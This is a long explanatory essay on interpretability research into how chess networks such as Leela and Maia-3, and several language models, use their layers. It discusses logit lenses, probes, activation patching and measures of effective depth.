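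Sandmann and colleagues had a good reason not to use a tuned lens. They were looking for layers that disagree with the final output, and a tuned lens is trained to match that output. If layer 10 preferred the right move and the full network a wrong one, training would push the lens's translation of layer 10 toward the wrong move and hide the disagreement. Training the translation on the best move instead would avoid this, but the translation might then learn some chess itself.

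The plain lens can also make an early layer look better than it is. In one puzzle, the full network finds a winning knight fork on d6. In most layers, the main alternative is a queen capture on a5.

| Readout | Knight fork | Queen capture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input | 32.1% | 0.2% |
| After layer 2 | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| After layer 6 | 0.5% | 58.3% |
| After layer 10 | 2.7% | 61.1% |
| After layer 12 | 1.7% | 56.5% |
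| After layer 13 | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| Full network | 65.3% | 12.2% |

The 32 per cent at the input can't come from recognising the fork, because no square has yet received information from any other, and so the vector on d6 doesn't contain the enemy king's position. Other moves by the same knight share a further 56 per cent, so the policy head seems to favour that knight by default. The fork then stays below 3 per cent from layer 3 to layer 12, and becomes the top move only in the last two layers. The lens can't show whether those two layers compute the fork themselves or convert information already in the middle layers into a form the policy head can read.

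### Correct moves that the last layers drop

In some puzzles, an intermediate readout ranks the correct move first, but the full network plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. The full network solves 88.6 per cent of 10,000 ordinary puzzles. Their other figures imply that roughly 450 of the 1,140 it fails, or about 40 per cent, are forgotten puzzles.

A few of these early successes could be luck, since a default preference for one piece will sometimes pick out the winning move, but luck is a poor explanation for most of them. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the final attention sublayer, just before the last MLP. The readout from one layer earlier already plays at a rating of 1670, so a correct move at that point is seldom an accident.

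The training target doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the target on these puzzles to check whether it favoured a wrong move. On average, it spent 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct one. In 77.5 per cent of the puzzles, the readout before the last layer was closer to the target than the full network's output was.

They suspect that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. To test this, they took measures such as king safety from the engine Stockfish and calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change them:

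$$\Delta c_l = \sum_m \pi_l(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_l(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $l$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the measure if the player makes that move. Suppose a quiet defence improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 40. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. If the next layer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises to 14, so that layer favours safety more strongly. In Leela, the early and middle layers favour moves that attack the enemy king and make threats, while the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

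Using positions from ordinary play, Sandmann and colleagues found the direction in the residual stream that most increases the full network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted the stream after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half the average size of the activations there. The network solved 519 more of the 10,000 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same shift, it solved 71.7 per cent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

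This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting. But making the network more aggressive also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the intervention does more than bring back dropped moves. Puzzles often reward a sacrifice or another forcing move, so a more aggressive network should do better on them in general. The 129 losses show that caution is sometimes right. The intervention also doesn't show how the last layers produce the preference for safety.

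Late computation can lower accuracy on some positions while raising overall strength. Leela's last layer adds almost 600 rating points in full games, but it also discards many correct solutions found by earlier layers. Even if a higher rating input makes Maia-3 rely more on its late layers, those layers may not improve its choice in every position where they gain influence. Other Leela networks, including some with 10 layers, also lose correct puzzle solutions in later layers, but nobody appears to have looked for this effect in Maia-3.

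A measure based only on attention heads could easily miss a correct move that appears in an intermediate layer and is later lost, because in most puzzles where this happens in Leela, the move drops out in the last MLP. If Maia-3's last MLP lowered a fork's logit by 3, Litman's sweep would detect this only indirectly, when removing a head changed the MLP's output.

### When a move commits

Litman used the logit lens on Maia-3 to check that his result didn't depend on removing heads. He read the fork's logit at 18 points: the input, the stream after each attention part and after each MLP in the eight layers, and the final output of the stack. The commit depth is the first point where the logit exceeds 75 per cent of its final value. With $z_r(k)$ for the logit at point $r$ and rating $k$, and points numbered from 0,

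$$\text{commit depth}(k) = \min\{\,r : z_r(k) > 0.75\,z_{17}(k)\,\}$$

He chose a high fraction because the readings are uncertain in the early layers, while the network is still processing the position. He used the move's logit instead of its rank because the rank also changes when the network suppresses other moves.

As the rating input rises from 700 to 2500, forks reach their threshold in later layers, the same direction of shift as in the centre of mass. Litman plots this and describes a "near monotonic rise" for pawns, bishops, knights and rooks, but he doesn't state how large the rise is, so it's unclear whether knight forks again shift furthest.

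The agreement is less surprising than it looks because the threshold changes with the final logit. The table uses invented readings in which layer 2 makes the same contribution at both ratings.

| Rating input | After layer 2 | After layer 5 | After layer 7 (final) | Threshold | Point of commitment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 700 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Layer 2 |
| 2500 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | Layer 7 |

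The fork is as readable after layer 2 at 2500 as at 700, and more readable after layer 5. It still commits five layers later at 2500 because the late layers add more to its logit, which raises the threshold of 75% of the final value. If the early layers bring the logit to $S$ and the late ones add $T$, the move commits early only when $S > 0.75(S+T)$, or $T < S/3$. In Litman's ablations on knight forks, an early head's effect stayed steady while the effects of late heads grew. If those late heads raise the fork's logit, they will delay its commitment even when the early layers contribute the same amount.

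Commit depth avoids some of the problems with ablation. No later layer can compensate for a missing head, because the lens leaves out all later layers. Commit depth also includes the MLPs and, unlike the centre of mass, accounts for sign. If the logit is 4 after layer 5 and the last layers lower it to 3, the threshold is only 2.25 and the fork commits early. A later commitment therefore suggests that late layers support the fork on balance, so commit depth is a partly separate check, although both measures respond to the same growth in late contributions.

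The threshold also depends on where zero falls on the logit scale, which is arbitrary. If a move's logit is 1, 3.2 and 4 at three successive points, the threshold is 3, or 75 per cent of the final value, and the move counts as committed at the second point. Adding 10 to every move's logit at every point changes the readings to 11, 13.2 and 14 and the threshold to 10.5, so the move counts as committed at the first point. Subtracting 2 from the original logits gives −1, 1.2 and 2, with a threshold of 1.5, which delays commitment to the third point. If a move's final logit is negative, 75 per cent of it is higher than the logit itself, so the rule stops making sense. Comparisons between forks and blunders should use log odds, or centre the logits first and set the threshold as a share of the rise from the input.

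Maia-3's policy head may also make commitment look late because it multiplies two vectors. If both point in their final direction but have only 80 per cent of their final length, the logit is at 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of its final value, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, both vectors need about 87 per cent of their final length. This would affect all ratings, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute commit depth than for its rise with rating.

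Using the first crossing is also risky when readings rise and fall across layers. In Leela's fork puzzle, the winning move is prominent at the input, disappears for most of the network and returns at the end. If readings in Maia-3 followed a similar pattern, the first crossing could indicate a very early commitment to a move, before the network had detected the fork.

Publishing the average reading at all 18 points for ratings of 700 and 2500 would resolve much of this. If the two curves match in the early layers and separate later, the late layers are adding support. If the early readings are lower at 2500, the network is also making less of the fork readable at the start. Commit depth rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

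### What a probe can find

The lens can detect only information that the policy head can read. Probes don't have this restriction, because the experimenter trains a new one for each layer. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to study AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

That network is convolutional, with 20 layers that each produce 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. To test whether a layer represents the bishop pair, they collected positions from human games, labelled each one according to whether the player had both bishops, and fitted

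$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ contains the layer's 16,384 numbers, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A penalty during training pushed the weights in $w$ towards zero, so that the probe relied on few of the numbers. They then measured its accuracy on positions it had not trained on. Repeating this for every layer and many training checkpoints gave what they call what-when-where plots, which show how well a probe can read a concept at each depth and stage of training. Besides 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins, they used the components of Stockfish's evaluation.

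One control was a probe of the same kind trained directly on the network's input, to show how much the layers had added. The other was a probe trained to predict random numbers, because a probe with thousands of inputs might fit almost anything.

A better score in a later layer means that a simple probe can extract the answer more easily there, not that the layer contains more information about the board. The input already determines whether a player has both bishops, for example, and no later calculation can add to that. McGrath and colleagues give the analogy of an encrypted image, which holds the same information as the original but is much harder to understand.

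A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and "not causation in any forms". Suppose a probe on Maia-3 could tell after layer 3, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a knight on f4 would fork the king and queen. The later layers might not use that information at all. To test whether they do, the experimenter could remove the direction $w$ from the stream after layer 3 and check whether the logit for the forking move falls. Belrose and colleagues ran this kind of test on the tuned lens and found that the directions that most influenced its readings also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's own output.

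Probes alone would not have detected most of the improvement in Maia-2's play as the rating rose. Probe results and play also differed on Leela's forgotten puzzles, where a probe could still decode a later move of the correct solution up to 79 per cent of the time even though the network went on to play something else.

Probes would nevertheless be the right tool for testing Tom Griffiths's prediction that a more skilled network recognises forks earlier. They could be trained to detect "a knight here would fork" after each layer, at ratings of 700 and 2500. Neither the centre of mass nor commit depth measures when the network first represents a fork. At 2500, for example, Maia-3 might represent the fork by layer 2 instead of layer 4, then use the extra layers to compare it with other moves. The probe would then detect the fork earlier, even though the centre of mass and commit depth both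 moved later.

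## Whether harder problems and more capable models use later layers

Besides raising the rating input to get better play from a network, an experimenter can give the network a harder problem or compare it with a more capable network. If good decisions need more successive steps of computation, both harder problems and greater capability should shift processing towards later layers.

### How Leela uses a later move

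A position is hard when the best move makes sense only because of the moves that follow. To collect such positions, Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using a second, much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept puzzles where the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, while Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The opponent's reply had to be easy even for the weak network, so that the solution followed a single line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

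In one position, a white knight moves to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move works only because of the rook move two half-moves later. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if Leela takes the rook move into account, it stores that information on the squares involved in the move.

To test this, they needed an altered board on which the knight move fails for a reason that is easy to miss. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10 per cent but barely lowered the weak network's log odds for it. They then used the altered board for activation patching, one square and one layer at a time.

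The square that matters most changes with the layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, h6 in this puzzle, because the two boards don't differ anywhere else. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the last layers g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations on the third half-move's square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square averages only 0.55, leaving aside the altered square and the first move's square.

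One attention head, L12H12, often moves this information from h4 to g6. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights on each board, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one weight that carries information from the third half-move's square to the first's, and the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

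Other heads seem to compute what the piece would do on its new square. For a rook on h4, these heads follow rook moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that such heads carry away from the third half-move's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Heads of this kind occur throughout the 15 layers, so Leela's look-ahead may not all happen in the last layers.

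They also trained a probe after each layer to find the third half-move's square, $t_3$, given the first's, $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^T U^T V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are the probe's parameters. Like an attention head, the probe compares the vector on g6 with the vectors on all 64 squares. Its accuracy mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92 per cent after layer 12. The probe reaches only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

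This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about a later move. It doesn't show that hard positions rely on later layers than easy ones, because Jenner and colleagues discarded the easy puzzles. Their selection also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. In the rest of the puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 weights combined.

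### Looking further ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, the player's third and fourth moves. He sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, numbering each new square in order. The knight sacrifice above has the pattern 112 because the first two half-moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. If all three half-moves land on different squares, the pattern is 123.

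If Leela worked through a line one half-move at a time, information about the seventh half-move should appear in later layers than information about the third. Most of Cruz's results don't match this prediction. Attention head L12H12 carries information to the first move's square from the third half-move's square and, in some puzzles, directly from the fifth or seventh, all within layer 12. In puzzles with five different squares, probes for both players' moves generally peak at layer 13.

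The signal is weaker for moves further ahead. A probe for the seventh half-move does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and patching that move's square has a small effect. Distance isn't the only factor, since the opponent's fourth half-move is harder to decode than the player's fifth.

The pattern of squares affects L12H12 more consistently. The head responds most to a future move when the two half-moves before it landed on the same square, and hardly at all when the future move is a capture on the square the opponent has just moved to. This roughly holds for half-moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, although Cruz lists a few exceptions. The type of puzzle also changes which head within layer 12 matters, with L12H12 mattering more when the line ends in checkmate and L12H17 mattering more when it doesn't.

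An attention head can do this because it reads all 64 squares at once. L12H12 can therefore use the fifth half-move without another layer first processing the third. Leela also seems to process alternative lines in parallel. In puzzles with two good first moves, Cruz patched the square of the third half-move in one line, which often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

Some of the work may still happen in sequence. In the pattern 11223, L12H12 moves information from the fifth half-move's square to the third's. It reads the residual stream as layer 11 left it, so it can't also pass that information to the first move's square in the same layer. A head in layer 13 could. Cruz found that L13H3 seems to carry information from the third half-move's square to the first's in puzzles of this pattern. He doesn't report testing whether the two heads form a chain, but even if they do, the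 longer line uses only one more layer.

Litman compares the shift in Maia-3 with the finding by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The comparison is suggestive, but planning depth is measured in moves, while the centre of mass is measured in layers. In Leela, looking two or four half-moves further ahead mostly uses the same few layers. A stronger Maia-3 could therefore rely on later layers without looking further ahead. This would fit the puzzle results, where puzzles with longer solutions didn't show a larger shift.

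### Harder questions and the depth score

Language models make it possible to test difficulty more broadly, because researchers have large sets of questions with known difficulty levels. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token passes through all the layers. Csordás and colleagues summarized the use of those layers with a depth score. It has the same formula as Litman's centre of mass, with a layer's importance in place of its causal mass. What differs is how they measure importance. They pick a point in the answer and skip layer $l$ for every token up to that point, by passing the layer's input on unchanged. They then look at the tokens after that point, where the layer runs as usual, and measure how much the contribution of each later layer $m$ has changed:

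$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_m - \bar\Delta_m \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_m \rVert}$$

Here, $\Delta_m$ is what layer $m$ normally adds to the residual stream, and $\bar\Delta_m$ is what it adds after the skip. The score is the largest change over the later tokens, averaged over the later layers. Taking the largest change accounts for layers that a model might use only rarely. A second version of the score uses the change in output probabilities for later tokens.

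They computed the score for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on two datasets. MATH contains mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. MQuAKE contains questions that chain several facts together, such as "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of this device was born?" Each link is called a hop. If the model found the inventor first, then the country and then the capital, more hops should require later layers. The depth score did not rise with difficulty on MATH or with the number of hops on MQuAKE. The result was the same for Llama 3.1 8B and for three models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series.

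They could have missed a small rise because they used only 20 questions per level. Each level also has different questions, which adds noise to the comparison. Litman removed this noise by measuring the same move on the same board at every rating.

In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested whether models work through a single problem step by step across their layers. They replaced one token's activations after a given layer with an uninformative average and recorded whether the answer changed. If a model computes the steps in order, the numbers for the last step should stay important until later layers, because the model can't use them before it has the earlier results. Instead, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same point, near the middle of the network. The Qwen models used more of their layers, but the same number for early and late steps.

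### What the second half of a language model does

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on what the layers after it compute. The effect on future tokens is even smaller, except for a few layers at the very top. But skipping a late layer changes the output for the token the model is currently predicting about as much as skipping an early one.

Other measurements change near the same point. Around the middle, each layer's contribution shrinks relative to the residual stream, and logit-lens predictions start to approach the final output. In much of the first half, the contributions tend to point against what is already in the stream, which suggests that they remove information. After the middle, they point in the same direction as the stream and strengthen what is there. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for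 the next token rather than building new intermediate results.

The late layers therefore matter for the current answer even though they depend little on each other. A large causal mass in a late layer could come from this kind of refinement, so it doesn't show that the network is carrying out a longer chain of steps.

More capable language models usually have more layers. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicts performance even after controlling for width. To find out what the extra layers do, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) with Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one, 1,344 maps in all, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations.

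The best matches between the two models were at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one matched a layer halfway up the other. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. If it first did what the smaller model does and then went further, its first 28 layers should match the smaller model's 28, and its last 20 should be hard to predict.

The comparison covered only one pair of models. Prediction error is also a coarse measure because it mostly reflects the largest components of the activations. If the 14B model did something new in its last layers on a few difficult tokens, the average error would hardly change.

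Two papers support the general picture. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers of language models behave like an average over many similar estimates. An extra layer then reduces the error a little, as one more measurement improves an average, without adding a new step. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models with different numbers of layers and finds that the layers of deeper models are less effective on three measures, one of which comes from Csordás and colleagues. It attributes this to the variance of the residual stream, which grows with depth until the last layers pass their input on almost unchanged.

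### Models trained only on arithmetic

Csordás and colleagues found one clear exception: in transformers with 244 million parameters that they trained from scratch on arithmetic problems, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, rather than both the question and the answer. The numbers in a question are mostly unpredictable, so a model trained to predict them may use some of its capacity to estimate their probabilities. The effect was also stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times. This evidence comes from inspecting four examples by hand.

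By contrast, training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same arithmetic noticeably raised the average effect of its later layers, which looked like a move to deeper computation. But in individual examples, the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the numbers for later steps stopped mattering at no deeper a layer than before. An average over layers can therefore rise even when the model hasn't started to work in longer chains of steps, which is a reason to be cautious about Maia-3's centre of mass too.

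### Effective depth and its thresholds

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) examines whether model size, training or problem difficulty changes a model's effective depth, the point where it switches from computing an answer to refining it. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which have 28, 28, 48 and 64 layers.

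At each size, Hu and colleagues compared a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a "distilled" version. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by training Qwen's base models on the written reasoning of its own, much larger R1 model. Litman mistakenly describes the study as comparing a model with its smaller distilled counterpart. The models of each size have identical architectures, so they differ in training but not in number of layers. This makes the comparison more relevant to Maia-3 than Litman's description suggests.

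Hu and colleagues located the effective depth in three ways:

- **Direction of the updates:** the layer where the average contribution stops pointing against the residual stream and starts pointing along it.
- **Distance from the final output:** the layer where the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
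- **Shared top tokens:** the first layer where the lens's five most likely tokens and the final five overlap by more than 0.3, or one and a half tokens on average.

Each ratio is the layer number plus one, because numbering starts at 0, divided by the number of layers. The table shows the ratios on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text.

| Model | Layers | Direction of updates | Distance from final output | Shared top tokens |
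|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B, distilled | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B, base | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 7B, base | 28 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14B, base | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B, base | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The distilled 1.5B model switches to refinement after 64, 75 or 86 per cent of its layers, depending on the measure. The lowest and highest figures differ by six of the model's 28 layers, much more than the model differs from its base version on any one measure. The percentage of its depth that a model uses therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

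The comparison between model sizes also depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly constant, and the direction of the updates supports this fairly well. On the other two measures, the ratio rises with size, which they describe as a mild trend. The 1.5B and 7B base models are especially useful to compare because both have 28 layers. On HellaSwag, the more capable 7B model gets halfway to its final output three layers later than the 1.5B model. This shift is in the same direction as in Maia-3, although the 7B model also has wider layers and entirely different weights.

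Distillation had no consistent effect. The distilled 7B model gets halfway to its final output one layer later than its base version on all three tasks, but the distilled 32B model gets there two layers earlier. Hu and colleagues suggest that the distilled models reason better because they write longer chains of thought, not because they do more work on each token.

To test the effect of difficulty, they measured effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AIME24 (a demanding mathematics contest for high-school students), and found it largely consistent. However, the changes from HellaSwag to AIME24 are less uniform across the 12 models than that finding suggests.

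| Measure | Later on AIME24 | Same layer | Earlier on AIME24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direction of updates | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Distance from final output | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared top tokens | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The first measure suggests a small shift to later layers on the harder task, by 1.75 layers on average. The third suggests no shift, or a slight one toward earlier layers. Even the first result wouldn't show that difficulty caused the shift, because the tasks also differ in subject and in the kind of text the model must produce.

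Thresholds can also fail completely. On GSM8K, the distilled 1.5B model has a ratio of 0.07 for distance from the final output, which would mean it starts refining its answer in layer 1. On the other two tasks, its ratios are 0.75 and 0.89. A bad reading from layer 0 may be the cause. If the divergence were 30 in layer 0 and 14 in layer 1, it would already be below half its maximum, although the prediction would still be far from the final one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two that use the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

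### A more controlled test of difficulty

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that loosely defined difficulty and averages over many tokens had hidden an effect. They gave models short family stories. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Each added relation makes the chain one hop longer, up to ten. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to finish its reasoning without writing down intermediate steps.

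The logit lens showed at which layer the correct answer became readable. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer whatever the length of the story. In the largest ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the rise began several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This supports the idea that harder problems need more layers, but only in some models, and none of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters.

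Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to find when models combine the relations. They changed one relation in a story so that the answer changed, then restored the original activations at the altered word, one layer at a time. If restoring them past some layer no longer brought back the original answer, the information had already moved to other words. In longer stories, it generally moved in earlier layers. The models used more layers for the harder problem by starting sooner.

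Using more layers can lower the centre of mass. Suppose a model combines the relations of a short story evenly over layers 10 to 20, which puts the centre at layer 15. If it starts at layer 6 for a longer story and still finishes at layer 20, the centre drops to layer 13, even though the model uses 15 layers instead of 11.

Training on the task made the effect of difficulty clearer. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, long stories took more layers to solve than short ones. These models also lost their general language ability and did badly on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only the attention matrices, using a lighter method called LoRA, the models kept their language ability and could handle longer stories. The answer then became readable at about the same depth for all story lengths, although the models still used more layers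 to combine the relations in longer stories. A general language model may need some of its layers for other kinds of text.

The last layers didn't always help. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens decoded the correct answer from intermediate layers for up to half of the ten-hop stories, but the final output was right for only a tenth. This resembles the puzzles that Leela solved in intermediate layers but got wrong in its final output, though Curth and colleagues think part of Phi-4-Reasoning's drop comes from a prompt format it wasn't trained on.

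Another approach is to let the model use more depth than it was built with. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) describes running the layers of trained models in new orders, leaving some out and repeating others. Accuracy rose with the total number of layers run, and harder inputs needed more of them. This shows that extra computation can help with hard problems, but not that an ordinary model, which runs each layer once, relies more on its later layers when a problem is hard. A model could process every problem the same way and still do better on the hard ones if it ran more layers.

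### Why Maia-3 might differ

As Litman notes, the studies of difficulty don't really contradict his findings, since the length of a puzzle's solution made no difference in Maia-3 either. The apparent conflict is about capability, where the experiments changed different things. Raising Maia-3's rating input changes the answer it is supposed to give to the same question. Csordás and colleagues changed the question, while the model's task was always to answer correctly. Hu and colleagues changed the model's weights. Neither of these two studies changed only the level of skill the model was supposed to show.

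Language models can also deal with difficulty by writing more. A hard mathematics problem may take 300 tokens to solve, most of them no harder to predict than the tokens in an easy solution. If ten of the 300 require insight and use layers that are three deeper on average, the average over the whole solution shifts by only 0.1 layers. Maia-3 has to choose its move in one pass, and Litman measured that one decision. The family stories are closer to chess in this respect, and researchers found some effect of difficulty in them.

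The choice of output may matter even more. The depth score measures effects on later tokens, but Maia-3 produces only one move, so it has no later tokens to measure. In the example below, two layers affect the current answer, but only layer 2 affects later tokens.

| Setting | Layer 2, current answer | Layer 6, current answer | Centre for current answer | Centre for later tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
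| Weak | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Strong | 1 | 3 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

For the same model, Litman's measure would show a shift of one layer and the depth score would show none. If the late heads in Maia-3 mostly refine the policy to match stronger players, that would agree with Csordás and colleagues, who found similar refinement in the second half of Llama.

Training on a single subject could also explain part of the difference. Maia-3 was trained only on chess, and the clearest cases of depth changing with difficulty come from models trained only on arithmetic or heavily retrained on family stories. But a narrow subject isn't enough. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examines models trained on proteins and finds that skipping many of their late layers barely affects later computation, much as in language models. In one of them, ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects are mainly the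 earliest. Unlike the arithmetic models, Maia-3 also has to predict the choices of people, who often disagree about the best move. Estimating the probability of each move could take up late layers, just as predicting text does.

The effect sizes are hard to compare because the models have different numbers of layers. Litman's shift of 0.88 layers for knight forks is 11 per cent of an eight-layer stack. The same percentage would be about three layers in a 28-layer model and seven in a 64-layer one, and Hu and colleagues' thresholds could detect shifts of that size. But if stronger play requires roughly one extra step regardless of network size, the shift in a 64-layer model would still be about 0.88 layers, or 1.4 per cent of the stack. Hu and colleagues' measures would probably miss it, because they only move in whole layers and vary by several layers between tasks.

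## What a shift towards later layers shows and how to test it further

Maia-3 runs the same eight layers at every rating, so a higher rating can only change what the layers do and how much each one affects the move. A later centre of mass could therefore mean that the network builds a longer chain of steps within those layers, or only that its late heads have larger effects.

### Longer chains or larger late contributions

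The centre of mass can move later whether or not later heads use the output of earlier ones. For example, L2H8 seems to find valuable pieces, and L5H2 follows knight moves. The two heads could form a chain, in which L5H2 uses what L2H8 added to the residual stream and contributes little without it. They could also contribute separately, with L5H2 working from the positions of the pieces, which are in the stream from the start. If the effect of L5H2 grows sixfold, the centre of mass moves later in both cases.

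Both arrangements seem to occur in Leela. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a 15-layer Leela network. For each attention part and each MLP, they trained a substitute that splits the computation into 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. They then removed one feature's contribution at a time and recorded how later features and the move probabilities changed.

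In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, move information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square. The vectors they add have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.17 for random features. Layers 7 and 8 therefore largely repeat what layer 1 does here. If the effects of these two later layers grew, the centre of mass would shift towards later layers without the model computing any extra step.

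Lin and colleagues also found strong dependence between layers. Where BT4 clearly prefers one move, removing a feature behind that move changes the later features behind it by 67 per cent on average. Between features behind the two leading moves, the average change is only 1.8 per cent. In one defensive position, the features form what looks like a chain of two late steps: a feature in layer 13 brings the information that a knight can defend h7 to that square, and a feature in layer 14 carries it to the square where the knight will land. But BT4 has no rating input, so these results can't show whether chains get longer as play improves.

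A late step can also simply move a finished result to the square where the model needs it. BT4, like Maia-3, scores a move from its start and end squares, and by the last layer almost all of the measured effect on the move comes from features on those two squares. A late head could therefore have a large causal mass because it moves a result to one of them.

A small network doesn't necessarily use its late layers for long chains of computation. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports that skipping late layers has weak effects in a protein model with 35 million parameters, which, like Maia-3, processes all its tokens at once.

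An experimenter could test for a chain in Maia-3 by blocking the path between two heads. Let $a$ be what L2H8 adds to the stream, $x$ the stream that L5H2 reads, and $g(x)$ the output of L5H2. The experimenter calculates $g(x-a)$, puts it in place of $g(x)$, and leaves $a$ in the stream for every other component. If $z$ is the fork's normal logit,

$$\text{dependence} = \frac{z - z_{\text{path blocked}}}{z - z_{\text{L5H2 removed}}}$$

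The result is 0 if L5H2 makes no use of L2H8, and 1 if its contribution disappears without it. The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | Rating input | Logit lost without L5H2 | Logit lost with the path blocked | Dependence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 700 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Larger late contribution | 2500 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 20% |
| Stronger chain | 2500 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 80% |

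Litman's sweep records only the first of the two losses, so it can't distinguish the last two rows. The ratio is also unstable unless the first loss is clearly above zero.

This version blocks only the direct path. Information from L2H8 might also reach L5H2 through an MLP in layer 3. To block every route, the experimenter would remove L2H8 completely, save the resulting output of L5H2, and insert it into an otherwise normal run. A larger effect than in the direct version would suggest that components between the two heads take part in the chain. Csordás and colleagues measured direct effects between pairs of layers in language models, and the same idea works for pairs of heads. L5H2 has 80 heads in earlier layers and L7H12 has 112. Testing all 192 direct paths on 500 positions at two ratings would take 192,000 passes, less than a sixth of Litman's sweep for one type of fork.

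### Would a stronger network recognise forks earlier?

Tom Griffiths expected a more skilled network to recognise forks earlier, and Litman writes that his data show the opposite. But the centre of mass doesn't measure when a network first recognises a fork, so it could move later even if Griffiths is right.

Maia-3 is not well suited to testing this expectation, because Griffiths's argument is about what a more skilled network should learn, and Maia-3 uses the same weights for players of all levels. If computing forks early is useful, those weights can do it at a rating of 700 as well as at 2500, and later layers can then adjust how much the fork affects the prediction for a player of that level. That would fit the results on Maia-2, where information about the board hardly changed with the rating. A fairer test would train two networks of the same design, one on games by weak players and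 one on games by strong players, and find the first layer in each where a probe can detect forks.

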